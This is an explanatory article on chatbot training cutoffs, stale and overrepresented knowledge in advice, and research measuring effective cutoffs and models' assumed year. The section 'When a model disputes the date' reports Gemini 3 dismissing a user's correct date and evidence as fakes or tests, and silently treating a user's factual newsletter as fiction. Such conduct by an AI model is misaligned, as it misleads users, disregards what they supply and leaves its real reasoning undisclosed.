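# Training cutoffs, outdated and overrepresented assumptions in chatbot advice, and whether models can signal what they do not know

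## How a chatbot's knowledge is fixed in training

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text. The model's developer stops collecting that text at some date, and the model's unaided answers come from the text collected by then.

Suppose that in August a medical society changes the first-choice drug in its guideline for a chronic condition, and a patient later asks a chatbot which drug doctors try first. The chatbot's developer trained its model on text collected up to June, which included years of articles, leaflets and forum posts recommending the old drug and nothing about the change. So the chatbot recommends the old drug as confidently as it would state the boiling point of water, even though that advice, which was good in July, is now out of date.

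This case is invented and simpler than most real ones. A real chatbot might search the web before answering, or warn that guidelines change. Whether either would help the patient depends on how the model arrived at its answer.

### From text to weights

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more likely. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the actual token. The penalty is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Lowering the total penalty over trillions of tokens stores a great many facts in the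 weights, because it is hard to predict the word after "the capital of France is" without them.

The penalty does not depend on whether a page is true or when it was written. Training adjusts the weights to make a page's wording more likely, whether the page is from 2012 and recommends a treatment or from 2026 and withdraws that recommendation. Unless the developer filters the pages or counts some more heavily, ten old pages will, roughly speaking, influence the model more than one new page.

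Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) puts the training text for its model Claude Opus 5 at more than 10 trillion tokens. That is more than five trillion words at the conversion rate in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page for a sister model. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages that Anthropic's own crawler gathered, software code, licensed and private datasets, and physical texts that the company acquired. Other AI models wrote some of the text, so an older model's mistakes can pass into a newer one.

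A pre-trained model only continues text. It might well follow a question with five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example answers, people's preferences between competing answers, and rewards for the better ones. Anthropic (2026) describes the same two stages for its current models in the model reports of its Transparency Hub, with pre-training on large datasets "to acquire language capabilities" followed by substantial post-training to make the model an effective assistant. Post-training can add facts, but it mainly changes behaviour, including how readily the model signals that it does not know something.

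A model's built-in knowledge is what it can answer from its trained weights, without search or supplied documents. Anthropic tests this with factual questions on 41 subjects, without letting the model look anything up.

### Why the knowledge stays frozen

Once training ends, the weights stop changing, so conversations do not alter them. If the patient pastes the new guideline into the chat, the model can use it in that conversation because the pasted text is part of the input it predicts from. But it will still recommend the old drug to the next patient who asks without supplying the guideline. Some conversations do feed into later models, which helps the people who use those models. Anthropic, for example, may train on chats from users who send feedback or otherwise permit it.

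A developer could in principle retrain a model every week, but training is expensive. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI built that model with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do the computing. Customers also want a model to behave consistently, so OpenAI offers "snapshots" that lock in one version, as described on its reference page *GPT-6 Astra*. Developers also have to test a model again whenever its weights change. For a single check on misleading behaviour in Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions.

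Between releases, newer information mostly reaches a model as text that someone gives it. A developer can do this with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that precede every conversation. Anthropic uses one in its own apps, partly to supply current facts such as which models it now offers, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. The company's updates to that prompt do not apply to the API, the service through which other businesses build Claude into their products. A hospital that built an assistant on Claude would have to write and maintain its own system prompt.

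Web search also works by adding text. The model issues a query, the surrounding software fetches results, and the model reads them before it answers. OpenAI lists search among GPT-6 Astra's tools, next to file search and a code interpreter. Search is separate from the model, and people can leave it off. Anthropic's *Models overview* notes that an organisation's administrator can disable it. Even when search is available, a model may not use it.

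### Cutoffs and release dates

Developers usually publish a model's stated cutoff, the date its training data ends. They release the model some months later, after cleaning the data (Anthropic mentions removing duplicates and classifying documents), running pre-training and post-training, and testing the result.

The dates below come from the developers, with two exceptions. The release date of GPT-6 Astra comes from Axios, and the cutoff of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, comes from TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a software directory listing, though the successor's release date agrees with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The Google date is the date of the model card, the short technical document that accompanies a model, as listed in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

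| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 18 May 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | September 2026 | 3 months |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | October 2026 | 4 months |
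| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | March 2026, but January 2025 in some domains | 2 September 2026 (model card) | 5 months, or 19 |

A higher version number does not guarantee newer knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 has since replaced Fable 5.1 at the top of Anthropic's range, but its cutoff is still June 2026. Models can also be released long after their cutoff. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, more than ten months after its September 2024 cutoff, according to *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026), a marketing blog's compilation from developers' pages.

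Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, gives March 2026 as the cutoff but warns that in some domains the model's knowledge may be "limited to January 2025". Google does not name those domains in the card, so a user with a question about tax or medication cannot tell which date applies. A model's effective cutoff for a subject is the date at which its demonstrated knowledge of that subject ends, and it can fall well before the stated cutoff.

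Anthropic handles the same difficulty by publishing two dates for each model. The training data cutoff is when the data ends, and the reliable knowledge cutoff is "the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable". For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives its training data cutoff as July 2025, five months later. A plausible reason for such gaps is that people keep writing about an event for years, so the last few months before any cutoff are thinly covered.

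Collection dates can also mislead because recently gathered data may contain no recent information. Anthropic gathered the newest data for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the month the model went on the European market, but the model's reliable cutoff is May. A page crawled in July may have been written ten years earlier, and the corpus also includes prompts and preference data from post-training, which need not contain any news.

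The lag grows after launch, because people keep using a model for a long time. On 1 September 2026, Haiku 4.5 was still the small model in Anthropic's current range, a year and a half after its reliable cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives the model of that name a cutoff of January 2026 and says Anthropic will not retire it before 9 June 2027. Anyone still using it then without search will get advice based on information more than sixteen months old.

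### Missing, superseded and skewed knowledge

The patient with the chronic condition could run into three different faults, and the training cutoff does not fully explain any of them.

If regulators approve a new drug in September, a model with a June cutoff has no information about it except perhaps some reports of trials. Many older facts are also missing, such as the opening hours of a village clinic, because they appeared in the training text once or never. When users ask about missing facts, the model may reply that it lacks the information or give a made-up answer.

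In the opening example, the model's knowledge is superseded, meaning that its answer used to be right but the society that issued it has since replaced it. This can happen even with changes that came well before the cutoff. If the society had revised its guideline two years earlier, the training text would have contained the new advice, along with many more pages repeating the old. The model would have learned both versions and might still give the older one.

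A model's knowledge can be skewed without being out of date. If the owner of a small-town bakery asks how to grow the business, and the training text is full of advice for software start-ups with outside investors, the model may suggest raising money and expanding fast. No authority has withdrawn that advice, and it is sound for some people. But the view is overrepresented, meaning that it appears in the training text more often than the number of people who hold it or its fit to the case would justify. These two standards can conflict, because advice that most business owners endorse might still ruin this bakery. Skew is therefore harder to measure than staleness, which a researcher can at least check by comparing the answer with the current guideline.

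The distinction matters because the faults should look different in the model's computation. When knowledge is missing, the computation may show it, since the model has little to go on and its probabilities may spread over many possible answers. Superseded knowledge is less likely to show. The training text contained abundant support for the old drug, so the computation may look just as it does for a correct answer, and even a perfect detector of whether the model has learned an answer would find nothing wrong. Knowing that guidelines change and that time has passed since the cutoff could help. The baker's case is worse still, because even knowing today's date doesn't help there.

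### Two senses of signalling

People who ask whether a model can signal what it does not know may mean either an internal signal or a self-report. An internal signal is a pattern in the model's computation that differs between questions it can and cannot answer. Researchers look for such patterns in the probabilities the model gives to its possible answers, or in the intermediate numbers it computes before answering. A self-report is a statement to the user, such as "I am not sure", "my information ends in June" or "please check the current guideline".

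An internal signal that an answer may be wrong and an expression of doubt in the text can each occur without the other. A model's computation might distinguish the questions it will get right from those it will get wrong, while its answers all sound equally certain, perhaps because post-training rewarded that tone. A researcher with access to the model's internals could then pick out the doubtful answers, but a patient who sees only the text could not.

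Warnings are even easier to produce when they aren't based on any signal that the answer may be wrong. Anthropic's help article correctly warns that its models "may not be aware of events or information" from after their cutoffs, but this applies equally to every question. A chatbot that added this sentence to every answer would be right to warn a patient asking about a drug, but it would also give the same warning about the boiling point of water. A warning is useful only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

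## Where a model's knowledge ends and what date it assumes

Google warns that Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains, although its training data runs to March 2026. Developers don't usually publish such warnings, but researchers who measure where a model's knowledge ends often find a gap of a year or more between the developer's stated cutoff and the cutoff suggested by the model's answers. Sometimes they find several cutoffs in one model.

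*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who uses a chatbot for tax advice. The developer advertises a cutoff of 2023, but the model's knowledge of the tax code actually ends in 2022, and the user cannot tell. The researchers, at Johns Hopkins University, called this actual end date the effective cutoff and found a way to estimate it without seeing the training data. The newest model they tested came out in early 2024, but their findings may still be relevant because the causes lie partly in Common Crawl, a web archive that Anthropic still lists among its sources.

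### Scoring old and new versions of a page

The method relies on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a given text. Perplexity takes the same penalty as pre-training, −log p for each token, averages it over a text of N tokens and then undoes the logarithm:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here xᵢ is the i-th token, and the vertical bar means "given the tokens before it". If a model gave every token a probability of one in eight, the perplexity would be 8, as if the model were guessing the roll of an eight-sided die. Text that closely resembles the training data tends to have a low perplexity.

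A single word can shift the result. Suppose a ten-token sentence in an encyclopedia article about the patient's condition names the drug that doctors try first, and the model gives the other nine tokens a probability of 0.5 each. For the drug's name, treated here as one token, it gives the old drug 0.6 and the new drug 0.1. The sentence then has a perplexity of about 1.96 with the old drug and 2.35 with the new one. The lower perplexity means that the model fits the older version of the article better, and a researcher can measure this without asking the model any questions.

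Cheng and colleagues did this on a large scale:

1. They took 5,000 of the most heavily edited articles on Wikipedia and downloaded each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. They computed the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. They averaged the results for each month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5%, because an article sometimes turned into a mere redirect for a month.
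4. They rescaled the monthly averages to run from 0 (the lowest) to 1 (the highest), and took the month at 0 as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Here is how that might look, with invented numbers, for a model whose stated cutoff is January 2023:

| Version of the articles | Average perplexity | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| January 2020 | 8.0 | 0 |
| January 2021 | 8.6 | 0.3 |
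| January 2022 | 9.4 | 0.7 |
| January 2023 | 10.0 | 1 |

This model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is January 2020, three years before the date its developer advertises. Real curves often have a broad, shallow bottom, so Cheng and colleagues treat the cutoff as a spread of likely dates. The estimate seems fairly robust, though, because the curves for small and large models trained on the same text reached their lowest point at the same date, and testing on 100 articles gave much the same result as testing on 5,000.

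Newspapers don't rewrite their articles every month, so the team instead scored 500 New York Times articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020 and looked for the point where perplexity began to rise. In models whose web data ended in 2020, it rose in early 2020. The method therefore gives the expected date for text with only one version, so the odd dates for Wikipedia are less likely to come from a flaw in the measurement.

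### Why the best match is often an old version

Some models did match their stated dates on Wikipedia. Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo, three early open models, were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020. All three models predicted the March 2020 versions best.

By contrast, RedPajama, a newer open model, best predicted Wikipedia versions from mid-2019, even though its training data included a copy from March 2023. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues indexed nearly 4 trillion tokens from several models' training sets, pulled out passages that closely matched the Wikipedia articles, and assigned each passage to the monthly version it most resembled. In RedPajama's data, over 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023.

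One reason is that new web crawls contain old pages. Other websites copy Wikipedia articles and never update them, so a crawl from 2023 includes versions going back to 2016. The developers of another model, FalconRW, removed Wikipedia's own site from their data, but the model still learned much of Wikipedia from copies elsewhere. Its effective cutoff was around January 2020, although its web data ran to early 2023.

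The other cause is that deduplication, the step in which developers remove repeated text, is imperfect. Two copies of an article on the Qing dynasty survived in FalconRW's data because their citation numbers differed by one. In RedPajama's data, even exact copies survived, including ten of an article about the actor Adam Sandler. The current version of an article usually appears once, while outdated versions accumulate.

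Successful deduplication can also make a model's knowledge older. Pythia's developers trained a second set of models on a deduplicated Pile, which no longer contained three copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia. These models didn't match the March 2020 version as sharply and fitted earlier versions better. This is the study's best evidence that the number of copies causes the shift, since the two sets of models differ in little except the duplicates. It also suggests that a developer who wants a model to match the current version of something can deliberately repeat that version in the training data.

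Cheng and colleagues could trace these causes only because some developers publish their training data. *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article from Ai2, which makes the open model OLMo, quotes Marone on this point. Cheng's team also applied the method to models with undisclosed data but could not verify the results. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the training text of their main models, so outsiders can't count the old copies in it.

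Perplexity is also a limited guide to what a model will advise. It shows which version's wording the model predicts best. RedPajama's training data also included the 2023 Wikipedia, so the model might still have learned facts that appear only in that version. The risk of outdated advice is greatest where the old and new versions put different words in the same place in a sentence, as with the two drugs.

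### Asking about dated events

A more direct approach is to ask models about news from successive weeks and see where the correct answers stop. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Lodz in Poland, does this with 1,713 questions about events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven a week. An AI model drafted some 8,400 questions from news reports, and the researchers picked the final set by hand. They kept questions that nobody could have answered in advance, such as the date of an actor's death, and rejected ones like "On what date in 2021 did Cinco de Mayo occur?"

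The team told each model to answer briefly, not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it had no answer. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 2 against a reference, and on a sample of 500 questions its grades agreed closely with those of two human graders. The team then put the scores in date order and ran an algorithm to find changepoints, dates at which the average score shifts. The algorithm allows for more than one changepoint, whereas CutoffBench, an existing test that uses sports and financial data, looks for a single threshold.

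The table shows some of the results, alongside the cutoff each developer states and the cutoff each model gave when asked.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured changepoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
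| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (Mistral) | none | 2023 | August 2022, February 2023, June 2023 |

A single cutoff date is enough to describe where GPT-4o's knowledge ends, but Claude Sonnet 4's scores fall in two steps. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later events. Anthropic's stated cutoff is close to the second drop, but a user who relied on it would not expect weaker answers about 2023 than about 2022. Of the 35 models tested, 22 had at least two changepoints, or dates at which their average scores shifted.

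Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these partial cutoffs may correspond to stages of training, such as a first round of pre-training that ended in early 2023 and a lighter update later. That could be true of some models, but 11 of the 22, from nine different developers, have their first changepoint in the same month, February 2023. It is unlikely that all nine developers finished a stage of training then. A shared cause seems more likely, such as a change in the mix of questions or in how much news reached the public web archives. However, the questions cannot simply have become too hard for every model, because GPT-4o and Grok-4 show no drop at that point.

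The first "cutoff" may consist entirely of Claude Sonnet 4 declining more often. It declined 28.7% of the questions from before February 2023 and 46.8% of those from the middle period. If every refusal scored zero, its average on the questions it did answer was about 1.75 in both periods. The scores alone can't show whether the model had learned less about the later events and correctly declined, or whether post-training had made it more likely to decline questions about recent dates.

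GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32.2% of questions about events after its changepoint, compared with 95.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Its average score on those questions was 0.19, so most of what it wrote about those events was wrong, despite the instruction not to speculate. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, declined 12.6%.

The questions are also an imperfect test of knowledge. A model has an even chance of guessing the winner of a tennis match between two players, and the grader could give credit for a plausible error, such as the reply that the boxer George Foreman is still alive. Such undeserved credit was too rare to hide the final drop in scores. For one model that Pęzik and colleagues checked, only 7.9% of answers about events after the cutoff received full marks.

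News questions test whether a model has information about an event, but not necessarily whether its advice takes the event into account. Pęzik and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether manufacturing workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The model answered from older and less protective American standards, expressed no doubt about how current they were, and did not mention that a European rule of February 2024 had set its limit at exactly that level. This is a single example, and the European rule would not bind an American factory. But the question doesn't mention a date, so neither the user nor the model gets an obvious cue that the answer depends on one. A model's knowledge also doesn't always end at a clear break, since accuracy on medical questions tends to decline gradually.

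### The year a model takes it to be

Unless the system prompt or the user supplies the date, a model answers as if it were the year its training makes most likely. If that year is 2024 and a patient asks about a guideline in 2026, the model lacks the information it would need to allow for two years of possible changes.

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University (2026) measured the year that models assume it is, using a verb-tense test and a direct question.

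The verb-tense test uses an unfinished sentence, "In [year] there". The natural next word is "was" after "In 1960 there" and "will" after "In 2045 there". For each year, the researchers compared the combined probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". The model's tense-based year, which the researchers call the associative current year, is the first year for which the present and future forms are more probable than the past ones. If the past forms get 0.7 against 0.2 for 2021, 0.5 against 0.4 for 2022, and 0.3 against 0.6 for 2023, the tense-based year is 2023.

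Across 13 base models, which have been through pre-training only, the tense test missed the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years, while the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues missed it by 2.71 years. The perplexity method missed by six months for the five models whose data ended in 2020, but by between three and just over five years for the other eight. The tense test never missed by more than two years.

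The comparison is a little unfair to the perplexity method, because Cheng and colleagues wanted to know which version of Wikipedia a model matches best, not where its training data ends. They had already shown that this version is often an old one. The two results are compatible, since a model can contain good evidence that the year is 2023 while the version of an encyclopedia article it matches best dates from 2019.

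The tense-based year seems to come directly from the training text. Ai2 pre-trained OLMo2, a later version of its open model, in two stages, first on general web text and then on a smaller, more selective collection. The 7-billion-weight version had a tense-based year of 2022 after the first stage and 2024 after the second. When van Adrichem and colleagues counted phrases like "In 2021 there was" in samples of the two collections, the counts implied 2020 for the first and 2024 for the second.

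The researchers asked for the year directly with ten prompts similar to "As of today, what is the year?" Base models need a text to continue, so their prompts were more like "Today, the year is". The smaller OLMo2 base model's answers varied widely, averaging 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years. After the first step of post-training, in which a model learns from example answers, it answered 2023 to every prompt.

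Practice at answering questions in post-training teaches a model to state one year consistently, and a further experiment showed that the dates in the example answers largely determine which year. When the researchers repeated the post-training without any examples containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still settled on a single year, but it was 2021. When they instead kept those examples and added 200 to the years in them, the model answered 2223.

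Facts were a much worse guide to the date than verbs. The researchers asked the two OLMo2 models about 18 things that change periodically, such as which city last hosted the Summer Olympics and who last became chancellor of Germany. The base versions gave the answer that was current at their cutoff only 4% of the time. In 81% of cases they gave a real but older answer, and in the rest they made something up. After post-training, the models gave the current answer 25% of the time and declined to answer 54% of the time. These are small models, and a large one would surely know more of these facts. But this may be the study's most important result for anyone worried about outdated advice, because the training text covered the period when the newer answers became true.

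### Trying to change the year

The obvious remedy is to tell the model the date, which many developers do in the system prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested how well this works by putting "The current year is [year]" in the system prompt, using every year from 1900 to 2250.

The main test used an OLMo2 model with 1 billion weights that had first been trained on examples containing a system prompt of this kind. When asked directly, the model gave the right year in 94.6% of cases. The year implied by its verb tenses was right in only 1.7% of cases, or about six years out of 351, and always fell between 2019 and 2030. For example, a model told that the year was 1988 would answer "1988" when asked but still complete "In 2005 there" with "was".

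Without the special training, the same prompt produced the right stated year only about half the time. Larger models didn't reliably do better. The researchers also tested nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families, with up to 27 billion weights. Three of the Qwen models stated the right year every time, but the best result for the tense-based year was 53.3%, and the rest were 40% or lower.

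Retraining did not fix the mismatch. When the researchers shifted the years in the post-training examples, the stated year shifted with them almost exactly. The tense-based year matched the target in only one of eight attempts and came within three years of it in two more. The researchers also edited the weights directly, using existing techniques for changing single facts. Edits aimed at the tense-based year brought it within six years of the target in all eight attempts, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. Edits aimed at the stated year left the tense-based year roughly unchanged.

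Van Adrichem and colleagues found a possible reason inside the 7-billion-weight model. One component of the numbers the model computes while reading a year largely controls the tense of the next verb. When they replaced that component with the one from a sentence about a different year, the tense changed to match. They found no part of the model that consistently controlled its answer to the direct question, as different wordings relied on different parts.

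It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Most of the 351 target years are unrealistic for a deployed chatbot, since a developer only needs to move the date forward by one to three years. Of the eight targets that the researchers report in detail, the closest to that situation is 2029, six years after the model's data ended, and the system prompt did move the tense-based year to the right place for that target. But this is also weak evidence, because it is one target on one small model. All the models were open and far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and the researchers did not test whether the tense-based year affects advice. A model that has been told the date may correctly allow for new guidelines even if its verb tenses still reflect an earlier year, or it may repeat the date when asked and otherwise carry on as if nothing had changed.

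### When a model disputes the date

At least one commercial model has rejected the correct date when a user supplied it. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model, includes an account by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, shortly before its release. When he told it that the year was 2025, the model rejected the date and kept giving reasons why he must be tricking it. When he showed it articles and pictures from that year, it called them fakes and cited small details in genuine image search results as signs that an AI had generated them. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the date and conceded. He thought he might have had an early version with an outdated system prompt, so the released product may have behaved differently.

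A correct date in the system prompt did not always help, however. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, describes asking the model for edits with a system prompt that gave the date as 18 November 2025. Google shows users a summary of the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and there Blair saw that the model was treating the date, and with it her factual newsletter, as fiction. The model then returned the edits without mentioning this in its reply.

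Three months later, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from February 2026, reported that the same thing was still happening with search switched on. When asked who led the US Department of War, Gemini 3 correctly named Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had described the news results as something that "screams alternate reality or satire" because they were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term. For other questions, it concluded that the search results were probably simulated and that someone was testing it. According to the post, it nearly always reached a reasonable answer, though only after much wasted effort.

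These anecdotes are about one model and don't show how often it happened. Blair guesses that Google had trained the model on so many tests that it came to treat almost anything surprising as another test. If so, the habit could affect advice in a way that the verb-tense experiments don't measure. A patient who pastes in a guideline dated after the model's cutoff is offering the same kind of evidence Karpathy did, and the model might follow the guideline or answer as though it were made up.

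## How repetition in the training text shapes answers

The year implied by a model's verb tenses is close to the year van Adrichem and colleagues calculated by counting phrases in its training text. A model's advice similarly depends on how often a recommendation appears in that text. If most pages about a subject make the same recommendation, the model tends to repeat it, and the way chatbots pick their words can make it appear in nearly all their answers.

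### Why prediction copies frequencies

Suppose the baker asks whether to expand. Of the training pages that answer this question, 70% say yes and 30% say no, and nothing else on the pages helps to predict which answer comes next. If the model gives "yes" the probability p, its average penalty over these pages is:

average penalty = −0.7 × log p − 0.3 × log(1 − p)

The average penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5, 0.61 when p is 0.7, 0.76 when p is 0.9 and 1.39 when p is 0.99. The minimum is at 0.7, so training pushes p towards the share of pages that say yes. Raising p further increases the average penalty because the model does so badly on the pages that say no.

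A perfectly trained model would therefore match how often people write something, which can differ a lot from how many people believe it. One marketing firm can publish a thousand pages, while bakery owners who are content to stay small may never write about it.

Real models may not reach even this ideal. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) examines attention, the step in which a model calculates how much weight to give each earlier part of its input. The model gives each part a relevance score and then exponentiates the scores, so a score 1 point higher produces about 2.7 times the weight. The paper proves that common items can end up with more weight than their frequency warrants. However, the proof is about a simplified recommender system, the kind that suggests products or songs, and it relies heavily on the assumption that later training does not undo the early advantage of common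 items.

### From a majority to near-unanimity

The model supplies probabilities, and the software around it then has to pick a token, a step known as decoding. Many systems adjust the probabilities first with a setting called the temperature, T. If pᵢ is the model's probability for option i, the adjusted probability is:

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent is 2, so the baker's 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09. Dividing each by their sum, 0.58, gives about 84% and 16%.

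| Temperature | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 1% |
| 0 (always the top answer) | 100% | 0% |

The winning answer doesn't need a majority either. If the pages split 40/30/30 between three recommendations, a system that always picks the most common answer will give the first one every time, even though 60% of the pages recommend something else.

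Even at a temperature of 1, where the answers as a whole keep the 70/30 split, each baker who asks gets one answer and cannot see the split. A real chatbot writes more than one word and can set out both sides if it has been trained to, but it often ends by recommending one of them.

### Old pages against new ones

The same arithmetic explains how a chatbot can recommend a replaced drug long after the guideline changed. Say the training text contains 10,000 pages with the old recommendation and 500 with the new one. The new recommendation makes up 4.8% of the relevant text. At a temperature of 0.5, it would appear in about one answer in 400, and if the model always chose the most likely answer, it would never appear. It would need twenty times as many pages to match the old one.

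This calculation is too pessimistic because it treats all the pages as interchangeable. Many pages carry a date, and a model can learn to associate the new drug with recent years. If the pages that mention 2026 include 400 with the new recommendation and 100 with the old one, the model could name the new drug 80% of the time when a question mentions 2026. Some pages say that the society has replaced one drug with the other, and a model learns more from these than from pages that only name the new drug. Developers can also remove old pages or repeat new ones.

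Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested how much a date in the question helps. They collected 8,746 cases from 2010 to 2024 in which a post such as head of state, chief executive or head coach changed hands. For each case, they compared the probabilities that four open base models, with up to 8 billion weights, gave to the old and new names. They did this once with a plain question ("Who is the…?") and once with a question that began with "As of" and a date in the newcomer's term.

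With the plain question, the old name was more probable in 53% to 54% of cases. Often the model had not learned the new name, so the team excluded cases in which the new name stayed improbable even when the question included the date. That left 28% to 66% of cases, depending on the model. In 4% to 10% of those, the model had learned both names but favoured the old one unless the question included the date.

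For these conflicts, adding a short date (such as "In 2023:") before the plain question put the new name ahead 61% to 81% of the time. An instruction to answer with the most up-to-date fact did so only 15% to 42% of the time. The comparison favors the date, because the team had selected cases in which a dated question works and because base models have not been trained to follow instructions. Still, it suggests that asking for "the latest advice" may work less well than naming the year.

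Hossain and colleagues suspect that models tend to use the old names because those names appear more often in the training text, but they tested this only indirectly. They also trained a detector to find the conflicts from the models' internal numbers, and it did little better than guessing. This result fits the earlier expectation that outdated knowledge leaves little trace in a model's computation.

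Dates are not a perfect cue, though. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) found that even when a model almost always matched a fact to the right period, a date well outside that period could sometimes mislead it.

When a page explains a change, the latest value is usually also the one it mentions least, so a model might learn to pick the rarest value instead of the most recent one. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) examined this with an artificial language in which documents assign a value to something and later change it. Training runs on the same kind of text could produce models that relied on different cues, and ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal the difference.

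More deliberate training can help a model keep old and new facts separate. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a modified form of preference training raised a model's score on questions about an earlier period from 0.78 to 0.95 out of 1, while the model also learned the new facts. The standard form of preference training left the model with a lower overall score than it had after training on the new text alone.

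### How closely models follow their training text

Exposure means how often a fact, name or view occurs in the training text. For plain facts, more exposure generally brings more correct answers. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a family of small open models, on questions whose answers the researchers could look up in the training text. Accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than 50 documents as for answers found in one to five. When the researchers supplied a relevant document with the question, exposure mattered less.

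However, the link between how often a fact appears in the training text and whether a model learns it is loose. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked a model with 1 billion weights during training and found that it forgot some facts that had appeared more than a thousand times and learned others that had appeared ten times or fewer. Repetition can also make a memorised answer harder to override. Across 31 models, *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that the more often a fact's subject appeared in the training text, the more models tended to give the memorised answer over a different one in the prompt, though the effect varied between model families.

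In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) measured exposure on a much larger scale. They indexed the whole training corpus of Ai2's OLMo 3 models, 7.4 trillion tokens, and counted how often it named particular people, places, organisations, artworks and products. To avoid false matches, they first had another model remove ambiguous names, such as "us" for the United States. For each of the five types, they kept the 200 entities with the highest exposure and the 200 with the lowest from a random sample of 5,000, which gave 2,000 entities in total.

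The researchers asked two OLMo models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, how popular each entity was. In one version, the models scored each entity from 0 to 1,000. In the other, they chose the more popular of two entities, and the researchers ranked the entities from millions of these choices, using a method similar to chess ratings. They also counted views of each entity's Wikipedia page from July 2015 to the end of 2024, when the corpus ends.

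The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with exposure. A value of 1 means the two rank the entities in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

| Measure | All entities | Lowest exposure | Highest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Smaller model, scores | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Smaller model, paired choices | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
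| Larger model, scores | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Larger model, paired choices | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The table shows that the models rank entities roughly by their exposure in the training text, and that the larger model does so more closely. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow exposure more closely than real popularity, but the table can't establish this because it gives only correlations with exposure. Comparing the two explanations would require the correlation between the models' judgments and page views as well. The correlations for all entities also look stronger than they would in a typical sample, because the researchers left out everything between the two extremes. Within either group, the correlations are much weaker.

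The study is also about fame, where following exposure is reasonable because being written about is part of what makes a singer famous. The amount written about a treatment or a business plan is a much weaker sign of its quality, and the researchers leave the study of claims and topics to future work.

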